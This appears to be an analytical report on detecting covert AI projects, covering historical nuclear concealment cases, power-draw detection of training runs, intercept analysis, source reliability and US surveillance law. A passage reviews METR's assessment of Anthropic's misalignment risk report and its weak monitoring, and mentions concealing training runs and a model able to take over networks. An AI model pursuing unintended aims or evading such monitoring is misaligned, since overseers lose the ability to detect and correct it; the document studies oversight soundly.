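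**Iraq before 1991.** Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. When the Gulf War started in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) recorded that UN inspectors later found more than twenty. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA had inspected for years, in buildings its inspectors had no right to enter.

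American analysts had also been looking for the wrong equipment. Iraq was using calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely abandoned as inefficient. An Iraqi defector described them after the 1991 Gulf War, and in June that year inspectors photographed lorries taking calutron parts away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. A secret AI project might similarly use large numbers of old or inefficient chips that an overseer had dismissed as unsuitable.

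**India's nuclear tests in 1998.** In 1995, American satellites spotted preparations for a test at Pokhran, and the American ambassador showed Indian officials an image while urging them to stop. India called off the test but learned what had revealed the preparations. In 1998 its engineers worked mostly at night and put heavy machinery back in its usual place by morning. The governing party had openly promised to acquire nuclear weapons, but American officials learned of the tests of 11 May from the prime minister's announcement. A review led by Admiral David Jeremiah partly blamed the intelligence failure on analysts' assumption that Indian leaders would think like American ones.

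In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, that might hold a secret reactor. After months of talks and a promise of food aid, North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999. The team found unfinished, empty tunnels.

**Iraq in 2003.** In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence about mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and who later admitted lying. UN inspectors visited more than 400 sites between November 2002 and March 2003 without finding such weapons, but the United States and its allies still invaded. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that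 Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme.

The American commission that reviewed the failure in 2005 said the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. They erred partly because they had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991. That experience inclined analysts to read missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, so a search that found nothing did little to change their minds.

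Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, in about 2001 with North Korean help. It hid the building behind false walls and a false roof, and the reactor needed no cooling tower because buried pipes would bring water from the river. American analysts had found the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In March 2007 Israeli agents got photographs of the inside from the Vienna home of Syria's nuclear chief, according to David Makovsky's "The Silent Strike" (New Yorker, 2012). Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it began operating.

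Syria's reactor would have produced about 25 megawatts of heat, roughly as much as 25,000 H100-equivalents. Its builders showed that the cooling equipment for a site of that size can be hidden. The reactor never ran, so nobody found out whether warm water in the river would have revealed it.

**Iran's plant at Fordow.** Western agencies were already looking for a plant like this. CIA director Leon Panetta told TIME that once the plant at Natanz became public in 2002, they assumed Iran would build another. Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the CIA noticed an anti-aircraft battery beside the mountain at Fordow in 2006. It took several sources and about three years to reach a "high-confidence conclusion" that the site was a covert nuclear facility. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says that the government did not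 disclose the site sooner because it needed a more definitive judgement.

The date when work started at Fordow is uncertain. Iran told the IAEA that it began in the second half of 2007 (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). That date suited Iran because it fell after March 2007, when Iran announced that it would no longer report new plants at the planning stage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* placed the start between June 2006 and June 2007. Covered entrances were visible in 2004, so Iran may also have reused an old tunnel, which would have left much less fresh digging for a satellite to find.

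Iran told the IAEA about the Fordow plant on 21 September 2009, four days before Western leaders made it public. American officials said Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. But in a question-and-answer document issued the same day, the US government said "We do not know" why Iran had come forward (Common Dreams, 2009). Whatever Iran's reason, the agencies had reached their conclusion about two years before Fordow enriched any uranium.

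| Case | Outcome | Delay | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Late discovery | About 16 years from the founding of Biopreparat | A defector |
| Iraqi enrichment before 1991 | Late discovery | Nine or ten years | A defector and inspectors, after a war |
| Indian tests, 1998 | Miss | No warning, after about a month of preparation | India's announcement |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998 | False alarm | About nine months to clear up | A visit |
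| Iraqi weapons, 2003 | False alarm | About two years to correct | Searches after an invasion |
| Al Kibar | Discovery before it ran | About six years from the start of construction | Photographs from inside |
| Fordow | Discovery before it ran | About three years from first notice | Several sources together |

Satellites helped find several of these sites, but overhead pictures alone didn't establish the purpose of any hidden building. That took a defector, a photograph from inside, a visit, or several kinds of evidence together.

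### Why the cases don't give a success rate

Five of the seven cases in the table involved a real programme, and agencies found two of those five before they worked. That 40% rate may overstate how often agencies catch secret programmes, because the table can only include programmes that somebody eventually discovered. If five others remain undiscovered, agencies caught two out of ten.

The score can also understate how often agencies succeed. They may have found programmes and kept quiet, perhaps because their governments settled the matter privately or wanted to go on watching. Adding five such cases to the original five would make the score seven out of ten. The public record is compatible with both figures and with many others.

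South Africa's nuclear weapons programme nearly stayed out of the record. The country built six bombs and dismantled them before President de Klerk disclosed them to parliament in March 1993. Foreign governments had suspected the programme since the 1970s, but they learned from him how many bombs it had built.

The same bias probably makes the table's average delay too short, because the programmes that took longest to find are the most likely to be missing. The record of false alarms is also incomplete, because most suspicions probably end when an analyst quietly changes their mind. The ones that became famous led to a public demand or a war.

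The cases still rule out some strong claims. Nobody can safely assume that a large secret always leaks, because a programme with tens of thousands of employees can hide its scale for sixteen years. Extensive concealment doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since even a heavily guarded plant inside a mountain can be discovered before it starts operating.

### Is AI easier or harder to find?

The best reason to expect agencies to do better with AI is that only a handful of companies in the world can make advanced AI chips, whereas Iraqi workshops could build calutrons from iron and copper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also cites this narrow supply chain as a reason to track chips rather than buildings. An overseer would locate the chips at the start and then keep track of them. It would miss any chips that a government had hidden before the first count,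 or that it smuggled or made in secret afterwards.

The other advantage for intelligence agencies is the amount of power an AI laboratory needs. A large cluster uses far more electricity than Fordow did and has to keep using it for months. The Indian engineers could stop work whenever a satellite was due and leave the site looking as it had the day before. An AI laboratory could also switch its machines off for an hour, but the substation and cooling equipment would still be there.

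Other features of AI make it easier to conceal. A military data centre would contain the same kinds of machines as thousands of civilian ones, while there are few innocent reasons to run thousands of uranium centrifuges under a mountain. Inspectors can pick up particles from enrichment on a cotton cloth, and seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear explosion. A dangerous AI model produces neither kind of evidence. Its builders can also copy it to another site in an afternoon, whereas Iraq needed a convoy of lorries to move its calutrons.

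*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. That seems right for research but less so for training a frontier model, which still takes a very large cluster. A large training site is therefore more comparable to the nuclear cases, and a small research group to Biopreparat. Such a group could work in an ordinary building under a civilian name and might remain hidden until a member talked.

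AI projects also move faster. Agencies needed about three years to become confident about Fordow, and that was soon enough because the plant still wasn't running. Huawei's site at Horinger went from cleared land to an open building in about 20 months. If agencies noticed a secret site built at that pace on the day the land was cleared, and took as long as they did with Fordow, they would reach their conclusion about 16 months after it opened.

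### The military complex near Beijing

The most prominent public candidate for a hidden AI site is a construction project about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that American intelligence officials believed it would be a wartime command centre for China's leaders. The site covers about 7.4 square kilometres, according to Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026). Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, said images of the site showed deep holes and tunnels for bunkers that could protect Xi Jinping in a nuclear war.

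Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. As cover, a command centre would explain the guards and the digging. The site has plenty of room, and a single large campus suits training better than scattered sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat.

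In what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, Webster also found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that China would try to conceal such evidence if the programme existed. This is true, but the lack of evidence doesn't suggest that the programme exists, because an ordinary command bunker would show none either. Analysts made the mistake of treating a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment in Iraq.

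The argument from size is weak as well. Webster compares the Beijing complex, at about 1,500 acres, with a 92-acre Meta campus in Louisiana. But 92 acres is the floor area Meta announced for its buildings. The whole property covers about 2,250 acres, which is larger than the Beijing complex. Space isn't the main constraint anyway, since a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take up about 0.3% of the complex and could fit on many Chinese military bases.

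Power and cooling are better tests. A bunker also needs electricity, but probably far less than 100 megawatts around the clock. The lake would help with cooling but might not hide much of the heat, since the warmer water could show up in satellite images.

Al Jazeera's images show workers roofing several of the central buildings between January and April 2026, with noticeably fewer cranes by the end. Those buildings probably didn't house a large cluster before then, but satellites can't show how far the underground work has progressed. Taiwan News quotes Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who saw signs of several underground facilities, possibly with passages between them, and said a fuller assessment would need more information.

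On the public evidence, a command centre is the much more likely explanation. New high-voltage lines, a large substation, pipes into the lake or deliveries of AI chips would strengthen Webster's case. An inspection could settle the question, as the visit to Kumchang-ri did, but China has no obligation to allow one. A treaty could create that obligation, though governments might still hesitate to request inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

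## Working out what a laboratory is building from what is collected

Analysts usually have to work out what a laboratory is building from photographs, messages and instrument readings, because agencies rarely collect a plain statement of it. An analyst who misreads a piece of this evidence may not find out for years.

### From an intercepted message to a judgement

In an invented example, an American agency intercepts a short message in Chinese from an engineer at a military research institute: "Ten-thousand-card training on day 40, loss still falling, postpone the cooling maintenance." Chinese engineers often call an AI chip a card, and *loss* is a measure of a model's errors. The message therefore seems to describe a training run on 10,000 chips that is still improving the model.

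Before anyone can read the message, a filter has to pick it out. The MUSCULAR taps alone supplied 181 million records in 30 days. Reading them all in that time would take about 12,600 analysts, each reading one record a minute for eight hours a day. Software therefore has to choose which records people see, usually by search terms or the addresses of known people. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss the engineer's message, which doesn't contain the phrase, while a search for "training" would find it along with many messages about training soldiers. AI can help at this step. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that the technology is particularly valuable for finding intercepts that people overlooked.

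Translation can also introduce errors. The Chinese word for training a model also means military drill, and the word for loss can also mean casualties. A translator who usually handles army traffic could turn a message about falling training loss into a report of falling casualties in a military exercise. Chinese also counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so a translator can easily get a figure wrong by a factor of ten.

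A technical analyst then has to ask what kind of card the engineer meant. Huawei has sold AI chips with about a third of an H100's computing power and others with about four-fifths. Running at 40% of their peak for 40 days, 10,000 chips would perform between 9 × 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, depending on the type. Either total would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues but fall far below the limit of 10²⁷ in two other proposals. The analyst also can't tell from the message what the model is for. It could be a weather model, which would have a loss too, although few weather models would need 10,000 chips for 40 days. The institute may also be renting the chips, so they could be in another province.

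Next, analysts compare the message with other evidence, such as whether any of the institute's buildings has enough cooling for several megawatts. They can mistakenly count the same evidence twice. For example, an allied agency's informant may seem to confirm the message when he has only heard about it from the same engineer.

Finally, an analyst writes a judgement. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American analysts, requires them to separate how likely something is from how confident they are in the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. An analyst might write that the institute is likely training a large model, then add that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one message. A one-line summary for a president may keep "likely" and leave out "low confidence".

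### Telling training from inference by power draw

The engineer's message leaves some doubt about whether the machines are training a model at all. Power readings could help. When a large model is being trained, thousands of chips compute at high power for a fraction of a second, then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the swings reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive at random and the software regroups them at every step.

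The rhythm wanders, though. One slow chip holds up all the others, and a hot day can slow the whole cluster. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that can follow a wandering signal. They cut five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame they measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Each frequency gets a score, the logarithm of its strength relative to the median for that frame. A program then picks one frequency per frame so as to make the following number as large as possible:

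V = (sum of the chosen scores − number of steps moved between neighbouring frequencies) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a strong line that the program can follow from frame to frame with few steps, so the score V is high. Inference produces scattered strong spots, and the steps needed to reach them offset most of what they add to V. In one example, an inference reading scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for reporting training.

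Kimpson and colleagues simulated their measurements because they had none from a real data centre. In half of the simulations, one large training run accounted for 90% of the peak power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. In the other half, inference replaced the large run. They set the threshold so that the method would wrongly flag 1% of the readings without a large run. At that setting, it detected at least 96% of the large runs, even when their frequency drifted widely. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the large runs when their frequency was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

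A 1% false alarm rate would produce about three alarms a day at an honest site, because each day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines all of a day's readings into one decision. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms. Most of the methods they simulated for hiding a run failed, and those that worked best made training much more expensive.

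The simulation's weakest part is its model of inference. Its model of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model themselves and never compared it with real readings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the method will raise more false alarms. They point out that some bulk inference jobs, and even the chips' power controllers, can produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

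A detected rhythm also doesn't show how large the training run is or what it is for. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses size by using total energy to limit the total work possible, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues consider this a weak limit against an operator who is cheating. Total energy use also can't distinguish training from other uses.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) provides some evidence from real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.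 The update at the end of each training step was the easiest part to recognise. Other kinds of chip might behave differently, and nobody has shown that the same fine detail would be visible from outside a building with thousands of chips.

### Whether a spy could take the readings

The method of Kimpson and colleagues needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Utilities usually record a customer's consumption about every 15 minutes, which is far too slow. Infrared satellites can't supply suitable readings either, because a roof takes much longer than a second to warm up or cool down.

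A covert observer would therefore need a fast meter on the site's power supply, or access to someone else's. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the overseer owns the meter, chooses its specification and can tell whether the operator has tampered with it. A spy who broke into the site's own power controls might find fast readings, but the operator could have falsified them. Some electricity grid instruments take dozens of readings a second, but they may be far from the data centre, and factories on the same line would add their own fluctuations.

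The probe on a single chip is even less suitable for spying because, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, it requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests another approach, checking whether a chip's power draw matches the work its operator has declared. A secret laboratory would not have declared any work to compare with the power draw.

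Power readings are therefore promising for inspectors but mostly impractical for spies. If an agency had someone who could put a meter on the main cable of a military data centre, that person could probably just find out from the technicians whether the machines were training a model.

### Why computing power does not settle capability

An analyst who knows how many chips a laboratory is using to train a model still cannot be sure how good the model is, because laboratories with the same chips can have different algorithms and data. They can also differ in how they train the model further after the main training run, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. This later training may take only a small share of the total computing and still change what the model can do.

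The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 cost much less to develop than leading American models and needed less infrastructure, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Its developers attributed these savings partly to better algorithms. They built R1 by training V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024, further to improve its reasoning.

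According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. At one kilowatt each, the chips would have drawn about 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which the public satellite methods seem to work. DeepSeek's total footprint was larger, because this estimate excludes earlier experiments and the company's other chips. Still, an overseer ranking laboratories by building size would probably have placed DeepSeek far down the list.

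Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. A commentary quoted by AI Frontiers took their surprise as a sign that the intelligence agencies hadn't looked closely enough to warn them. That is possible, but the agencies may instead have given secret warnings that busy officials didn't read or believe.

There was plenty of public evidence to base a warning on. DeepSeek had published papers about its methods during 2024 and previewed a reasoning model that November. Somebody had to read this material and see what it implied, but that didn't require covert collection. A military laboratory that published nothing would be much harder to assess.

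AI Frontiers argues that governments should watch for new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, as well as count chips and data centres. This is good advice but hard to follow, because none of these advances can be photographed. A new algorithm may be a few lines of code, and an agency would usually have to get it from a document or a person. Much of the research behind such advances needs only small clusters, so an agency might not know which building to watch.

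American agencies have since said little in public about what particular Chinese laboratories can do. The Cipher Brief reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in its annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, called China "the most capable competitor in this field". According to the assessment, China aims to overtake the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. Anyone could have reached both conclusions from press reports, though the classified version may contain more.

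Carlos Perez, an intelligence specialist at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China has models it hasn't made public and that outsiders have limited visibility into them. The article gives estimates that Chinese models with published weights trail the best American ones by three to seven months. Perez thinks the true gap could be smaller or larger.

The same difficulty arises with American companies. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress shows a clear acceleration only if its unreleased models are counted. Outsiders who tested only the released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had barely changed.

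### What invited evaluators could conclude

Evaluators who have a company's cooperation are a useful comparison, because they can usually see more than a spy could. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written on behalf of METR, examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from its models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend.

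The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

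Jurkovic and colleagues describe their METR review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so a spy who stole that report would have had the same main document. But METR also got Anthropic's comments on a draft. A spy couldn't ask the company anything and couldn't be sure the stolen copy was complete or even genuine.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but even with the laboratory's help their range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so knowing the field well was evidently not enough to predict it.

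An evaluator and a company can also read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors.

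The comparison is a little unfair to spies, because METR was asking whether a model has hidden aims and how far AI is speeding up research. Those questions are harder than whether a laboratory exists or has started a large training run. Spies may also see candid emails that a company would not show an evaluator. With good access to the files or the staff, an agency could probably establish the size of a project, its dates and what its staff think of it.

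An intelligence agency would have much more trouble establishing that a secret model was safe than finding evidence that it was dangerous. METR couldn't confidently rule out misalignment even when a company was cooperating, so a spy's assurance about a military laboratory would deserve very little trust. But a single genuine test result showing that a model can take over computer networks would be enough to worry a government, even if the agency had seen nothing else.

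### The agencies' own shortage of chips

Intelligence agencies could use AI for much of the filtering, translation and technical reading, but in 2026 the American agencies were short of the chips needed to run the best models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require data centres with liquid cooling and a lot of power. The agencies hadn't set aside enough money for these data centres in earlier years.

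The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to fix this. As of May, Congress still had to approve the money, and the administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to buy computing capacity sooner. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $9 billion would pay for about 240 megawatts, enough to run roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of xAI's Colossus 2. Secure buildings probably cost more, so the agencies might get less.

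Money alone wouldn't solve the problem quickly. Classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones, and companies can't simply convert a commercial site for secret work. Analysts could use better models on unclassified networks, but doing so might expose secrets. As a stopgap, the White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, which can run on older chips, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain threat. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA, so the agency needed a separate agreement to use OpenAI's models.

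The shortage probably matters most for sorting through large volumes of intercepts. It matters less for testing a stolen model, because the weights of a two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, which any large agency could spare.

Agencies also need people to check the results, and more chips won't provide them. If an AI system finds ten times as many interesting messages, someone who understands both Chinese and machine learning still has to decide which of them mean what they seem to mean.

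### How much to believe a single source

Even a good source only changes the odds. In the following illustration, all the numbers are invented. Before hearing from a source, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden AI project. If the project exists, the source has a 70% chance of reporting it. If there is no project, the source still has a 10% chance of reporting one by mistake. Imagine 1,000 countries in this position:

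| | Source reports a project | Source reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project exists | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No project | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The source reports a project in 160 cases, and the project is real in 70 of them. A report therefore raises the probability that a project exists from 10% to about 44%. The source reports nothing in 840 cases, of which 30 have a project, so the lack of a report lowers the probability to about 4%.

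Countries without a project are nine times as common in this example, so even a low error rate among them produces more false reports than true ones. The resulting 44% is lower than most people would expect from a source that detects 70% of real projects. Under Directive 203, an analyst would have to call the project "unlikely" at 44%, even though the report had more than quadrupled its probability. A leader who heard only that word might ignore a serious warning.

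The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same report would raise an estimate of 1% to only 7%, and an estimate of 50% to 88%. Two analysts with different starting estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same report and still disagree about what to do.

If a source's access hasn't changed, further months of silence from him add very little evidence. A source who missed the project in January because he works in the wrong building will miss it in May too. An analyst who treated five silent months as five independent pieces of evidence would lower the probability to about one in 2,200, giving the silence too much weight.

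These figures assume that the country isn't trying to fool the source, but it has good reason to try. According to AI Frontiers, a country close to a breakthrough will probably spread false information to look less advanced, perhaps using AI. A country with no project might also plant false reports to look stronger than it is. The table shows what happens if a country with a project suppresses half of the true reports, and if planted evidence raises the rate of false reports from 10% to 25%.

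| | Chance of a report if the project exists | Chance of a report if it doesn't | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 70% | 10% | 44% | 4% |
| Half of true reports suppressed | 35% | 10% | 28% | 7% |
| False reports planted | 70% | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| Both | 35% | 25% | 13% | 9% |

With both kinds of deception, the analyst's estimate stays close to the initial 10% whether or not a report arrives. Planted files in a watched network could have the same effect as a deceived informant.

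The analyst wouldn't see the rates in the table and couldn't easily estimate them from experience, because an agency seldom learns about the projects its sources missed. After a report, an analyst who still believed the figures in the top row would put the probability of a project at 44% when it was really 13%. If the source reported nothing, the analyst would put it at 4% when it was really 9%. If the deception went a little further and made the two reporting rates equal, the source would be worthless, even though it would still be sending reports.

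## What the law allows at home and abroad

American intelligence law depends mostly on who the target is and where an agency collects the information. It leaves the agencies largely free to spy on foreigners abroad, so the NSA can break into a military laboratory in Beijing without asking a judge. The agencies have little power to watch American companies covertly, although these companies run many of the leading AI laboratories. The NSA can't lawfully break into an AI company in San Francisco, for example, just because the company's work looks dangerous.

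### The main American rules

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a building or read someone's email. To issue one, a judge must find *probable cause*, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government also needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for national security reasons. The Court has never decided whether it needs one to wiretap foreign powers and their agents, as Liu explains in *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2023). Foreigners abroad generally have no protection under the amendment, even if an agency collects their messages inside the United States.

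The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs most electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes in the United States. A special court of eleven federal judges hears the government's requests in secret, without the target present. For an individual order, the Attorney General must approve the request and a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order can last up to 90 days for an American, 120 days for other people and a year for a foreign government.

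Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, is much less demanding. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification that describes how the agencies will choose targets and handle the data. If the court approves it, the NSA itself picks the targets, who must be foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. The government can then order American phone, internet and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, up by half from the 232,432 that Liu reports for 2021.

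Most of the NSA's spying abroad doesn't involve the court. *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan first issued in 1981, lets agencies collect intelligence overseas under their own procedures, without a judge's review and sometimes without a specific target. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) describes SOMALGET, an NSA programme that recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The Attorney General must approve the procedures for handling information about Americans, and inspectors general and the intelligence committees in Congress can review the programmes.

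All these rules depend on the term *US person*, which covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. Feldman notes in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that Executive Order 12333 excludes an American-registered company from the term if a foreign government directs and controls it. A company's nationality therefore depends mainly on where it is incorporated, which may have little to do with who owns its chips or where they are.

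### Section 702 after its lapse

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Members had argued for years over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search messages collected under the law for information about Americans. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, as temporary head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Democratic support for the law collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

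Collection continued because the court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing approvals remain in force until they expire. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group.

Companies still have to obey the orders they receive, but some might challenge them in court instead. In KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), two lawyers assess that risk differently. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, didn't think the lapse was a disaster but called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have avoided. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected the court to deal with challenges quickly and noted that refusing can cost a company $250,000 a day.

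By mid-November, Congress hadn't decided whether to restore the law through its annual defence bill. President Trump had said he might extend it by executive order, but an official told The Washington Times (2026) that such an order couldn't authorise new certifications. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target when they collect inside the United States.

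The lapse matters little for spying on a Chinese military laboratory, whose staff are unlikely to discuss their work on an American service such as Gmail. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that the lapse doesn't affect collection under Executive Order 12333. It matters much more for spying on foreign companies that use American cloud services.

### Four possible targets

The rules as they stood in early December 2026 lead to very different results for four targets that an AI overseer might care about.

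| Target | Main rules | Who approves | Does a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese military laboratory in China | Executive Order 12333 | The agency, under its own procedures | No |
| A Chinese company renting cloud servers in the United States | Section 702 until March 2027, then individual FISA orders | The NSA, within limits set by the court; later a judge | Yes |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia | Executive Order 12333 | The Attorney General, if the American company is the target | Probably not since the lapse |
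| An American laboratory at home | Fourth Amendment and individual FISA orders | A judge | Yes |

The military laboratory is the easiest case, because it belongs to a foreign government and is abroad. Spying on it also fits the purposes President Biden set for signals intelligence in Executive Order 14086 (2022), which include understanding foreign governments' capabilities and intentions. The order forbids agencies to collect trade secrets just to give American companies an advantage. Under that wording, the NSA could copy a Chinese model to find out how dangerous it is, but not to help OpenAI build a better one.

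The law is more complicated if the agency wants to read the email of an American citizen who works at the laboratory, or to do more than watch. Slowing down a training run would normally be covert action, which requires a written finding by the president and notice to Congress. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, and in 2018 Congress extended that exemption to secret military operations in cyberspace. The same operation might therefore need different approval depending on whether the CIA or the military carried it out.

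Section 702 can be used to target a Chinese company that rents American servers, because it applies to companies as well as individuals and cloud providers have to obey its orders. Messages between the company's engineers clearly count as communications, and files they store in the cloud probably do too. It is less clear whether the work done by 10,000 rented chips counts. An overseer might most want the provider's record of how many chips the company used and for how long, which is more like a bill than a message.

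The subject also has to fit one of the court's certifications. In 2023 officials disclosed that these covered foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, and weapons proliferation. A private AI company doesn't obviously fit any of these, although government lawyers could argue that a company with military customers is a related entity.

Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024 to include any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants, but not for data centres. A landlord who rents out racks and never handles the tenants' data could therefore receive an order. A bill in Congress would narrow the definition again.

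The Chinese company could avoid Section 702 by renting through an American subsidiary. It can set one up in Delaware for a few hundred dollars, and the subsidiary would usually be a US person unless the Chinese government controlled it. From March 2027 the company might not need a subsidiary to avoid Section 702. Without Section 702, the agencies would have to convince a judge that the company was a foreign power or an agent of one. A state-owned arms maker would qualify, but the case would be open to dispute for a private company that only has to stay on good terms with the Communist Party.

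The agencies couldn't get round this by using Executive Order 12333, because electronic surveillance inside the United States must go through FISA. But they could use the order to hack the same company's servers in Shanghai. If Section 702 isn't restored, a Chinese company's servers may therefore have more legal protection from the NSA when they are in Virginia than when they are in China.

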